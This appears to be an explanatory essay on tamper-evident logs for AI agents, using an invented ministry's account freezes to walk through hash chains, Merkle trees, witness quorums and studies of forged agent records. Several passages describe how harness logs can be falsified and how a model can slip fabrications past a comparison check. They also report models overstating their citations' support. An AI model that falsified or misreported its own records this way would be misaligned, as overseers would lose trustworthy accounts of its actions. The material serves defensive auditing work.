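The hashes protect privacy. A thief would learn very little from them, and the operator can still honour a customer's legal right to have personal data deleted. An operator that wants the raw data can store it in a separate system, linked by record number, but after a hostile change of leadership that system is the most likely to be missing. The hashes would still be useful if the bank had kept the exact text of the order, because the successor could hash it and show that it matched the log. If nobody had kept the text, someone might recover a bare account number by guessing, but not an order with a paragraph of reasons.

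The pseudonyms are a more serious problem for a successor. They protect junior staff from harassment, but the list matching pseudonyms to people can also disappear in the two weeks before a handover. To address the same worry, Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead publish the name of the person who made the decision and show only an outside supervisor the names of those who objected.

The draft is stronger on when entries must be written. The first version, which Sharif submitted in March 2026, let an operator write every entry after the event. The August revision requires an entry before the action for some refusals. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires one before an agent moves money, changes anything outside itself or delegates a task.

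It also recommends that, above the lowest trust levels, a component independent of the agent should write the log, because such a component has no incentive to leave anything out. That holds only if the component's owner has no such incentive either. Another IETF draft, for a log called AGTP-LOG, has a "governance platform" sign the entries so that agents cannot forge their own. The same limit applies if the ministry runs the platform.

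### When only the harness writes the record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who was not present for an agent's run can check the record of it. The study first examined the source code of sixteen frameworks, the software kits for building and running agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the harness itself, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit. No human rechecked these particular verdicts.

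The easiest protection to add is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The researchers added one to a coding agent called aider, then made aider's harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28 records because it protects entries only from later changes, and these entries were already false when they were written.

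Records can also go wrong without any bad intent. Dai and colleagues examined 365 records that nobody had altered and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, a widely used research harness. If a model sends several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejects the message and prompts the model for a single call, but the record it saves omits both the message and the rejection. These gaps affected 19 of 28 runs with one of the three models.

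To test whether a careful reader could spot a false record without technical help, the researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks and gave the records to human volunteers and three language models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro). With the records, the models identified what had been wrong with the code in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with at most 17 per cent when they saw only the finished code.

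They were much worse at noticing that the record itself had changed. The researchers altered 115 records by removing, changing or inventing one item in each. They first checked that a strong model shown both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Claude and DeepSeek each noticed 49 per cent of the altered records, but Claude wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the clean ones and DeepSeek 20 per cent. Gemini noticed 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of the clean records, so its warnings were of little use. By majority vote, the humans noticed 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

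When the harness had left out a reply, neither of the two models tested could tell such records from honest ones. All three models also overstated the share of their citations that were corroborated, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Newer models would probably do better, but a forger can use newer models too, and a reader with only one account of a run has nothing to compare it with.

### A second writer

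Dai and colleagues therefore added a second writer, a recorder outside the harness's control that keeps its own account of the same run. It records at two points that a harness cannot avoid. The harness has to send the model a request to get any output, so a program between the two copies every request and reply. Anything else the harness does requires acting on the computer, so another part of the recorder logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The researchers confined 84 of the runs to a closed network whose only exit led through the recorder, and no run managed to connect around it.

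A short program then compares the two accounts. Anything missing from the harness's record is an omission, and anything found only in that record is an invention or a rewrite. In the ministry's case, the second account might show that the model asked to freeze account 118 while the harness's log has no such request. Or the log might contain a reassuring sentence, "holder notified", that the model never wrote. The program doesn't judge plausibility, so writing a false entry well doesn't make it harder to detect.

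The fairest test used 84 runs with a model from a third vendor, GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs began, so they could not tune them to the results. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The gaps it reported in some clean records were calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 altered records in five formats. The false-alarm rate in that test is less certain, because the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, but only one after they added more.

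The researchers also gave a model the rules and the second account and asked it to get one fabrication past the comparison in each of 100 attempts. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the sentence had occurred, not how often. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

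Some remaining gaps would matter a great deal to a successor. The comparison does not check the instructions the harness gives the model, because no outsider saw where they came from. One of the inventions it missed in the earlier test was in a user's instruction. If someone added an order from the former minister to the ministry's log, the comparison would not flag it. An investigator could still search the second account for what the harness had sent to the model, but that would not show who had typed it.

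A harness can also pass false results to both the model and the log. Dai and colleagues built one that changed failed software tests into passed ones before either the model or the record received the result, so the copied model traffic contained the same false results. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because it records a program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. It raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. But the process log holds only the exit code, not the program's output. If the police database returned nothing and the ministry's harness reported to the agent that an account holder had a fraud conviction, the exit code would still show a successful lookup, and only the police database's own log could expose the false report.

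The tasks were small programming jobs of at most seven minutes each, and there was only one operator. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on agents that run for weeks. Storage should not be a problem, since the second account needed only about 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, although the researchers' own version took up 2.78 times as much.

### When the operator rewrites the second account

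These results depend on the operator being honest. A ministry that owns the machines could rewrite both the harness's log and the second account so that they agree, and comparing them would not reveal the changes.

The model provider also stores copies of the model calls, and the operator cannot edit them, so checking against them would expose a ministry that had rewritten both of its own accounts. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues fetched the provider's copies of all 708 model calls. Every copy matched the second account byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same results when it used the provider's copies instead.

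But somebody has to obtain the copies while they exist. Under the default periods described earlier, the successor in the invented case would arrive too late to get them. A ministry that runs an openly available model on its own servers has no outside provider, and Dai and colleagues accept that the second account is then only a consistency check under the operator's control. The provider's copies also don't cover what happened after the model replied. The best outside evidence of that would probably come from whoever received the orders, in this case the banks.

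### Numbered channels

Deleting an entry is the simplest way to falsify a log, and the remaining entries can still look orderly. HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues proposed in August 2026, makes deletions detectable by numbering events. It places recorders at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each recorder gives every event on its channel the next number. If the ministry's agents sent 400 freeze orders and the log contains only 390, ten numbers are missing and an investigator can see where. The recorder also links the entries in a hash chain, so renumbering them afterwards would break the chain. An alarm can go off as soon as the entry after a gap arrives, possibly while the old government is still in office.

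Before the agents start work, the operator also has to sign and publish a list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it does not. A successor can then tell evidence that never existed from evidence that has gone missing. South African investigators often could not tell the difference, because the lists of files had disappeared along with the files.

Gaps in the numbering can reveal missing records only for events that received a number. An agent that acts through a channel without a recorder, such as a private messaging account that nobody listed, leaves no gap. Removing the last ten entries leaves none either, because no later number follows them. A recorder under the ministry's control could also leave an event unnumbered. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder within one organisation. A design can, however, compare that recorder's records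 with those of other organisations, such as the provider or the banks, and reveal contradictions. Nobody has yet built HANSARD, and its designers leave open whether recording at all five points would be affordable in everyday use.

### Stopping the agent when recording fails

A recorder can fail because a database crashes, a disk fills up or a network drops out, so the operator has to decide beforehand what the agent should do when that happens. The agent can stop until the recorder is back, which engineers call failing closed, or carry on and leave a marker showing that an action went unrecorded, which they call failing open.

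In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) measured the drawbacks of each choice. The tests used Oathpost, a system Shaw built to decide whether an agent may make a given tool call. Oathpost writes each decision to a hash chain in a database and answers the agent only after the database confirms the write, so the agent gets no decision if the write fails.

Shaw ran the system 70 times, 65 of them with one of 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database or a full disk. Each of the 125,112 decisions that reached a client was in the chain exactly once. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed writes before they were safely on disk, and crashed it in five runs. The chains lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified, because a chain that loses its newest entries is still valid.

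In a further test of 17,810 tool calls, some with faults and some without, no call under the stopping rule ran without a recorded approval, but this meant refusing 364 calls. Under the other rule, every call ran and left a recorded decision or a marker. Sixty-five calls left both, so adding up the two lists would count them twice.

When the system was not busy, recording took roughly 13 of the 29 milliseconds the server spent on each decision, or about 45 per cent. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second while answering 99 out of 100 requests within half a second, although the rate varied between 19 and 64 across repetitions. That would be ample for the invented ministry, whose 400 freeze orders would take about seven seconds. Even with twenty lookups per account, the whole job would take less than three minutes. The unsafe database setting raised the rate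 only to 59.6, so an operator who used it would risk losing entries for almost no gain in speed. Distance from the database has a much larger effect. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange with the database, the rate fell to about one decision per second.

All of this ran on one laptop, and Shaw wrote both the system and the program that checked it. The tests covered accidents, but not an operator who wants entries to disappear. They also showed that such a chain records decisions, not actions. The chain contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's own client software would already have timed out. An entry that permits the agent to freeze account 117 therefore does not prove that the agent froze it.

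For freezing accounts, stopping seems the better rule. Most freezes can wait an hour, and if the agent carried on, an official who wanted an unrecorded run could break the recorder first. The markers would not be much of a safeguard, since Oathpost first writes them to a file on the machine where the agent's software runs. Carrying on makes more sense where a halt is dangerous, as with an agent that dispatches ambulances. An agent that stops is also easy to sabotage by filling up a disk. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, in which the operator can choose a rule for each class of tool, so a ministry could stop the freezes and keep the lookups going. Oathpost carries on by default, so an operator that never changes the settings gets the weaker protection.

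### What attested hardware adds

Every recorder described so far runs on a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to control the recorder. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that anyone who holds the signing key for NovaFabric's records could sign a false one, and that no later check would detect it.

HANSARD keeps its signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot normally read or change. Such hardware can also produce an attestation, which is evidence of what program is running inside. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. An outsider can compare this hash with that of the published recorder software. If they match, and the recorder created its signing key inside the protected area, the outsider has good reason to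 believe that the software wrote the entries, rather than an administrator.

This would help an honest successor. A former minister could no longer dismiss an entry by claiming that the new government had typed it in, because nobody in either government would ever have held the key. But the new government could still start a fresh copy of the genuine recorder, set the clock back and feed it invented events, unless someone outside had kept evidence of the original log.

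The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that the recorder software does what its published code is supposed to do. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, most easily with physical access, which a ministry has to its own servers. Attestation also doesn't verify that the inputs are true, so if the harness feeds the model a false police record, the recorder will still sign it.

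Officials could also bypass the hardware by running a second copy of the agent on an ordinary machine with no recorder. The banks would still receive the freeze orders, and the banks' files might be the only trace of what the agent had done.

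## Sealing a log so that changes show

Suppose the ministry's log holds an accurate entry for each of the 400 freezes. Either government may still want to edit it, the old one in its last two weeks or the new one in its first months. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop people from altering or destroying digital records in their own custody, so they aim to ensure that someone can detect it afterwards.

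### Chaining the entries together

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked hashes in the early 1990s to prove when a document existed. The rule is:

Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ)

Here Xₙ is the nth entry, Cₙ is the hash stored with it, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value such as zero.

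Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy version behaves in much the same way. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the account number and keeps the last two digits. The ministry's log starts with orders to freeze accounts 117, 118, 224 and 342. Starting from 0, the first calculation is 7 × 0 + 117 = 117, so the first hash is 17. The second is 7 × 17 + 118 = 237, so the second hash is 37.

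Account 118 belongs to an opposition party, and an official who wants to hide this changes the number to 811.

| Entry | Original account | Original hash | Rewritten account | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 17 | 117 | 17 |
| 2 | 118 | 37 | 811 | 30 |
| 3 | 224 | 83 | 224 | 34 |
| 4 | 342 | 23 | 342 | 80 |

If the official changes only the account number, the check on entry 2 fails because the new number gives a hash of 30 and the log still has 37. Entries 3 and 4 pass because their account numbers and the stored hashes before them haven't changed. If the official also replaces 37 with 30, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because 7 × 30 + 224 ends in 34 and the log has 83. Replacing 83 with 34 then makes entry 4 fail.

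*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, uses a chain like this and also numbers the entries. Its checking program reports the first break and whether a missing number, a mismatched link or a changed entry caused it.

### Rewriting the whole chain, or cutting off its end

Once the official replaces the last hash, 23, with 80, every check passes again. Anyone who controls the whole chain can do this, and a computer could do it in moments for a log of 400 entries. Only someone who has the old final hash from another source can detect the change, and *aiAuthZ* has the same limit.

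Saving the final hash elsewhere reveals changes only if nobody can rewrite the log and still get the same final hash. This is easy with the toy hash, because the official can also change the last account from 342 to 385 and the chain will end in 23 again. SHA-256 has so many possible values that nobody knows a feasible way to do this.

Cutting off the end takes even less effort. If the official deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining hashes, 17 and 37, are still correct. Shaw's crashed databases lost their newest entries this way by accident. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) points out that an intruder would want to delete the newest entries, which date from just before the break-in. A departing government may want to do the same with entries from its last weeks in office. An outsider who had saved the hash 23 and the number of entries would notice that two were missing,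 but one whose latest saved hash was 37 would not.

### Erasing the key after each entry

Another defence needs much less contact with the outside. The cryptographers Bellare and Yee defined its goal, forward integrity, which means someone who takes over a machine today cannot forge what it recorded yesterday. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a practical way to achieve it.

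Their logging machine puts a seal on every entry, using a kind of hash that nobody can compute or check without a secret key. It starts with a key, A₁, and shares it with a trusted machine somewhere else. After sealing the first entry with A₁, it computes a new key from the old one and erases the old one. It does this again after every entry:

Aₙ₊₁ = H(Aₙ)

Suppose an intruder takes over the ministry's machine after entry 400 and finds A₄₀₁. Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot work out A₂ or put a valid seal on a changed entry 2. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every seal. The design also encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's sealing key, so the intruder cannot read the old entries either.

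However, the intruder can compute A₄₀₂ and all the keys after it. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after a takeover, because the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants. A valid seal on one of those entries is therefore no evidence that the entry is true. An intruder who arrives after the machine has sealed an entry but before it has replaced the key can also forge that entry.

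Forward integrity would therefore be most useful if the old government kept an honest log and people suspected the new one of doctoring it. It gives little protection against an old government that planned ahead, because its officials could have kept a copy of A₁ and resealed the whole log at any time. For the same reason, Crosby and Wallach assume that the logging machine may never have been honest, whereas forward integrity depends on the machine being honest until some moment of failure.

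The outside holder of A₁ has to be trustworthy too, since anyone who can check these seals can also forge them. Ma and Tsudik mention a later version by Holt that uses public-key signatures, so people can check the log without holding a secret.

Deleting the newest entries can still go undetected. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a finished log ends with a closing entry, and the machine then erases its last key, so an intruder who arrives later can't shorten the log and write a new closing entry. But a log still in use has no closing entry, and Ma and Tsudik observe that the trusted machine can't detect a shortened log unless it knows how many entries to expect. Otherwise, a log cut off at entry 350 looks the same as one from a machine that recorded nothing after that entry.

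They also describe a risk in asking the trusted machine to check only the last seal. Suppose the intruder arrives at entry 400, changes entry 350 and recomputes the hash chain from there, which requires no key. The old seals on entries 350 to 399 no longer match, but the intruder has the current key and can put a valid seal on entry 400. Checking every seal will reveal the change, but a reader who has only the last one checked will accept the altered log.

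Ma and Tsudik's design merges all the seals into one and erases the separate ones, so removing any entry makes the merged seal fail. But checking one entry requires checking all of them.

None of this stops anyone from deleting the log. Schneier and Kelsey recommend media that cannot be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout, although a ministry could still burn a printout. They note that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer to keep a log that could not be erased.

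### From a chain to a tree

A chain is an inefficient way to prove anything about a single entry. If the holder of account 224 asks whether the freeze is in the log, the ministry has to supply data for every entry from the freeze onward. Comparing an old version of the log with a new one also requires going through every entry added in between.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing each entry, then combining the hashes in pairs, level by level, until one top hash remains. Suppose the ministry's log has grown to eight entries, with accounts 355, 465, 486 and 529 added to the first four. In a toy tree, the hash of an entry can be the last two digits of its account number. The tree combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits.

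| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Top hash, covering all eight entries | 64 |
| Groups of four | 69, 81 |
| Pairs | 37, 10, 50, 31 |
| Single entries | 17, 18, 24, 42, 55, 65, 86, 29 |

The first pair gives 7 × 17 + 18 = 137, so its hash is 37. The second gives 7 × 24 + 42 = 210, so its hash is 10. Combining those two hashes gives 7 × 37 + 10 = 269, so the hash of the left half is 69. The right half works the same way and gives 81. Combining the two halves gives 7 × 69 + 81 = 564, so the top hash is 64. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the top one.

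Browser makers and certificate companies already use such trees in public logs of the certificates that prove websites' identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the specification for these logs, adds one precaution that the toy tree lacks. The log puts a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it, and a 1 in front of two hashes before hashing them together, so that nobody can pass off a combined hash as an entry.

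**Proving that an entry is present.** To show that the freeze of account 224 is in the log, the ministry sends the account holder the entry and three hashes: 42, 37 and 81. The account holder already has the top hash, 64, from a source other than the ministry, and can check the proof in four steps:

1. The entry's own hash is 24.
2. Combining 24 with 42 gives 210, or 10.
3. Combining 37 with 10 gives 269, or 69.
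4. Combining 69 with 81 gives 564, or 64, which matches.

If the ministry had sent an entry for account 242 instead, the same steps would have produced 46. The account holder never sees the other seven entries, only hashes, which reveal little as long as the entries are too long to guess. The proof stays short because doubling the log adds only one hash. A log of 400 entries needs at most nine hashes, and one of 80 million needs at most 27.

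**Proving that the log has only grown.** A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's size and top hash at one moment. Suppose an outsider saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries. The log's top hash was then 33, made by combining 69 (the hash of the first four entries) with 50 (the hash of the fifth and sixth). The ministry now presents a log of eight entries with a top hash of 64 and has to prove that the first six haven't changed.

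It sends three hashes: 69, 50 and 31. The outsider first rebuilds the old top hash by computing 7 × 69 + 50 = 533, or 33, which matches the saved checkpoint. To rebuild the new top hash, the outsider combines 50 with 31 to get 381, or 81, and then combines 69 with 81 to get 64, which also matches. Both calculations use 69 and 50, which together fix the contents and order of the first six entries. The outsider now knows that nobody has changed, removed or reordered those entries, without having seen them.

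If the official had changed account 118 to 811 in the meantime, the hash of the first four entries would be 20 instead of 69, and the new top hash would be 21. The ministry would have to send 20 to produce 21, but then the old top hash would come out as 90 instead of 33. If it sent 69, the old top hash would match but the new one would not. With a real hash function, the ministry would have no feasible way to make both match.

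### Eighty million entries

People had used Merkle trees for fixed data long before 2009, when Crosby and Wallach introduced an efficient way to prove that each new version of a growing log keeps the earlier entries unchanged. Laurie and colleagues describe the tree in their specification as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's, except in how it handles a number of entries that doesn't fill the tree.

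To test the design, Crosby and Wallach collected four million log entries from their department's servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to get 80 million. Proving that a randomly chosen entry was in the log took about 3 kilobytes of data. With a hash chain, the same proof would have required an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 14-gigabyte log itself.

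Their program added 1,750 entries per second on one core of a 2007 desktop computer and signed a new checkpoint after each. Signing took 83 per cent of the processing time, so moving it to other processors would have raised the rate to 10,500. The program produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 per second for entries scattered across the whole log, because the disk had to find each one. Even at the slower rate, it could have produced a proof for all 400 account holders in about 13 seconds.

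The same tree can support searches whose results an investigator can check. Suppose each entry carries the balance of the frozen account, and each combined hash also covers the largest balance below it. If a successor asks for every freeze above 10,000 euros, the operator can skip any branch whose largest balance is lower, and the successor can check that it skipped no others. But the operator has to choose these labels when it sets up the log, and whoever adds the entries has to label them honestly. A successor could not search for freezes of opposition accounts unless the entries recorded which accounts belonged to the opposition.

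*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents, combining a hash chain with Merkle trees built over batches of agent actions. In tests with mostly artificial workloads, the system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action. Perfect detection was to be expected, since the mathematics guarantees it if the code is correct and the checker has a genuine earlier hash. The small overhead is more informative, because it leaves operators little excuse for not sealing their logs.

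### Someone has to check

A Merkle tree has the same weakness as a chain if nobody outside keeps its old top hashes. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide to software for running such logs, warns that an operator could then alter a record and recalculate the entire tree without anyone being able to tell.

Crosby and Wallach therefore treat auditing as part of the design. They assume that the log's operator may be completely dishonest, but that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Whoever adds an entry must pass the resulting checkpoint to the auditors at once, before anyone can persuade them to go along with a change. The auditors then demand proof that each new checkpoint extends the old ones. They must also compare checkpoints with each other, in case the operator shows them different logs. In the ministry's case, the banks could pass on the checkpoints, since they already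 receive the freeze orders.

If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint, it can safely tamper with any entries covered by that checkpoint alone. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could save effort by checking a random sample, since an operator who tampers regularly will eventually be caught. If auditors check one checkpoint in ten, an operator who tampers every day will almost certainly be caught within two months. But a ministry may need to tamper only once, and if it rewrites a new entry before the next checkpoint goes out, it has a nine in ten chance of going undetected.

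The timing of checkpoints matters for the same reason. The ministry's agents can send 400 freeze orders in a few seconds. If a checkpoint leaves the building only at midnight, officials have the rest of the day to rewrite the logged orders, and the midnight checkpoint will cover the false version. Crosby and Wallach's program could sign a checkpoint after every entry in 2009, so limited computing power is no reason to wait until midnight.

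### Signatures that may not last

A checkpoint may be needed as evidence years later, and the cryptography behind it can weaken by then. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used the hash function SHA-1, though they recommended a stronger one in their conference slides. Researchers have since produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so SHA-1 is unsuitable for new logs.

Signatures are the more urgent concern. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased AI models, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding the details. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, understands that there has been a substantial advance in attacking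 at least one system in public-key cryptography, the family of methods that includes digital signatures.

Experts disagree about which methods are in danger. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reads the US government's advice as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less convinced in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because the government's older guidance already favoured the same alternatives.

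If a signature method fails, a forger could produce a checkpoint with an old date and a valid signature from the former ministry. A top hash that an outsider wrote down at the time would still help, because comparing hashes requires no signature, but the outsider would have to prove when and from whom they received it. The two companies say that the newer post-quantum signature standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. An operator setting up a log now should probably use those, and re-sign its old checkpoints while people still trust the old signatures.

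Hash functions seem safer, although the evidence is indirect. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) discusses an attack that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. The attack reached seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and does not threaten the full version. AES is not a hash function, but hash functions also rely on repeated scrambling rather than on the mathematical problems behind most signatures.

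### False, missing and deleted entries

A seal protects false entries as well as true ones, as Dai and colleagues' false records showed. It also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes between using a log to refute a claim and using it to confirm one. Suppose the ministry insists that its agents never froze an account without approval. One authentic entry for a freeze that is missing from a complete list of approvals is enough to refute the claim. But a sealed log with no such entry cannot confirm it, because the log would look the same if the recorder had left out an unapproved freeze. So a successor can use the log as evidence against the ministry with some confidence, but should be much more careful about using it to clear anyone.

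A saved checkpoint cannot restore a deleted log, but it can make stray copies much more useful. South African officials took documents home as insurance, and anyone shown one years later had to wonder whether it was genuine. A successor with a checkpoint from before the handover could verify a complete copy of the log from any source, even an anonymous leaker or a disgraced former official, by recomputing the top hash and comparing it with the checkpoint.

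A single leaked entry is harder to verify because it also needs a proof, which includes hashes that nobody can produce once the tree is gone. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an entry immediately asks for a proof that the log contains it. If the ministry's software sent that proof to the bank with each freeze order, the bank could keep it as a receipt of a few hundred bytes.

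## Outside witnesses who stop a log from being rewritten

A bank that has kept its receipt can prove that the ministry's log contained a particular freeze, but it cannot tell from the receipt whether the ministry has shown everyone else the same log.

### Two valid logs

In a split view, a log's operator shows different histories to different people. Suppose the ministry keeps two versions of its eight-entry log. The first records the freeze of account 118, which belongs to the opposition party, and the ministry uses this version to produce the banks' receipts. The second is identical except that it lists account 811 instead of 118. At the handover, officials give the new government the second version.

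With the toy tree, the first version has the top hash 64 and the second has 21, and the ministry signs a checkpoint for each. When the new government inspects its version, every hash fits its entry, no number is missing and the signature is valid. The ministry can also prove that entries have only been added to this version, because its software has been extending both versions side by side. The other version would pass the same inspection. Neither contains any trace of the other, so checking one more thoroughly won't reveal that the other exists.

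An outsider with an old checkpoint can catch a log that somebody rewrote later. In a split view, the log's operator shows different versions to different outsiders. Each outsider's checkpoint keeps matching the version they see, so they can discover the deception only by comparing checkpoints with someone who was shown another version. If the bank's checkpoint has the hash 64 for eight entries and the new government's has 21, the ministry has signed two histories that cannot both be true. The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log to sign two checkpoints that no proof of growth can connect, so the pair is strong evidence against whoever held the signing key. But the new government may never learn that the bank kept a checkpoint. It could also create a split view itself by showing a court a harsher version than the one it inherited.

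### How a witness decides whether to sign

A witness is an outside party that makes the comparison routinely, signing a checkpoint only after verifying that the log has grown without changing its past. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, from C2SP, a community project for cryptographic specifications, defines the process. The log's software sends the witness the new checkpoint, the log's size when that witness last signed, and a proof that the log has grown from that size without changes to earlier entries. The witness verifies the log's signature and compares the old size with its own records. If the sizes match and the proof is consistent with the top hash it saved last time, the witness saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped signature.

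Suppose a witness last signed the ministry's log when it had six entries and a top hash of 33. The ministry first submits the true version, then tries to get the witness to sign the clean one.

| What the ministry submits | What the witness has on file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from 6 to 8 entries, top hash 64 | 6 entries, 33 | The proof works, so the witness signs |
| 8 entries, top hash 21 | 8 entries, 64 | Refusal, because the same size has a different top hash |
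| Growth from 6 to 8 entries, top hash 21 | 8 entries, 64 | Refusal, because the witness last signed at 8 entries |
| Growth from 8 to 9 entries in the clean version | 8 entries, 64 | Refusal, because no proof can start from 64 |

The witness may keep a refused request that carries the ministry's valid signature, as possible proof of misbehaviour. It has to compare a new version of the log with the last one it saved, and save the new one, in a single step. Otherwise the ministry could send a short and a long version at the same moment, and if the witness saved the short one last, the ministry could then replace the entries that appear only in the long one.

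According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, another C2SP specification, a witness's signature on a checkpoint means that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen. This helps a successor detect that the end of a log is missing. If the ministry's log has 400 entries and officials hand over the first 350 with a genuine older checkpoint, the signatures on it will be suspiciously old. The successor can also submit a checkpoint with the log's valid signature to the witness and give the wrong old size. Under the protocol, the witness then returns the size at which it last signed, here 400.

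That reply contains only a number. The specification does not define how investigators should get the signatures themselves from a witness. A witness only has to store the latest checkpoint for each log, so someone else, such as the banks, should keep the earlier ones.

Witnesses don't read a log's entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that they cannot tell whether the contents are legitimate, so other parties have to check them.

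### How many signatures to demand

A reader who relies on a single witness has to trust it completely, so readers normally require signatures from a quorum, a minimum number of witnesses from a fixed list. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes an online directory of encryption keys that works this way. The users' software requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's company, Geomys.

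Valsorda writes that readers are safe from a split view unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log, but this is true only if the investigator also sees enough signatures. Otherwise, one dishonest witness can be enough. Suppose witnesses A and B are honest, and a third, C, works for the ministry. The ministry shows A the true version and B the clean one, and C signs both. The bank then sees valid signatures from A and C on the true version, and the new government sees valid signatures from B and C on the clean one.

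The general rule is a matter of counting. If the bank demands *a* signatures and the successor demands *b*, out of *n* witnesses, then at least

a + b − n

witnesses must have signed both versions. Honest witnesses never do that, so the ministry needs at least this many accomplices. In the example it needs 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Had the new government insisted on all three signatures, the ministry would have needed two. Valsorda makes a related point about a looser policy: if readers accept any three of ten witnesses, the log has to supply its monitors with signatures from at least eight. With seven witnesses and five signatures required by everyone, a ministry log would withstand two dishonest witnesses and keep working with two offline.

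The bank and the successor also have to use the same list of witnesses. If a log's users and its monitors trust entirely separate witnesses, the log can show each group a different tree and nobody will notice, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds logs of this kind. A new government would recreate this situation if it dismissed all the old witnesses as its predecessor's friends and brought in its own.

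The ministry could also register the clean version as a separate log, with its own name and key. Honest witnesses would sign both logs, because each would be consistent with its own earlier entries. To rule this out, the ministry has to publish in advance which log its agents use, and the banks should keep a copy of that announcement.

### Letting the bank refuse unlogged orders

In Valsorda's directory, the software rejects a key unless it comes with a proof that the key is in the witnessed log. If banks required the same proof for freeze orders, the ministry could not freeze an account without first entering the order in the log, and the witnesses would see the log grow. This would solve part of the completeness problem, which seals alone cannot do. Collecting the witnesses' signatures adds less than a second in Valsorda's system, so the delay would hardly matter for a freeze.

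The rule works only for actions that an outsider carries out. The ministry can search its own database, for example, without an outsider having to accept the request. The banks must also be willing to refuse a government order that arrives by telephone, and a bank that depends on the government for its licence may not be.

Somebody also has to read the log. Account holders have the strongest reason to look for their own entries, but publishing the log would expose all of them, and hashing the account numbers wouldn't hide them because they are easy to guess. Valsorda had the same problem with e-mail addresses and solved it with a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. An account holder could ask the ministry for their account's value and search the public log for it, without learning anything about the other 399 accounts.

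Valsorda's directory can honour a deletion request by withholding the value for that address, after which newcomers cannot find the entries. A departing ministry could do this to all 400 account holders at once by destroying the private key, which would leave its successor unable to find their entries.

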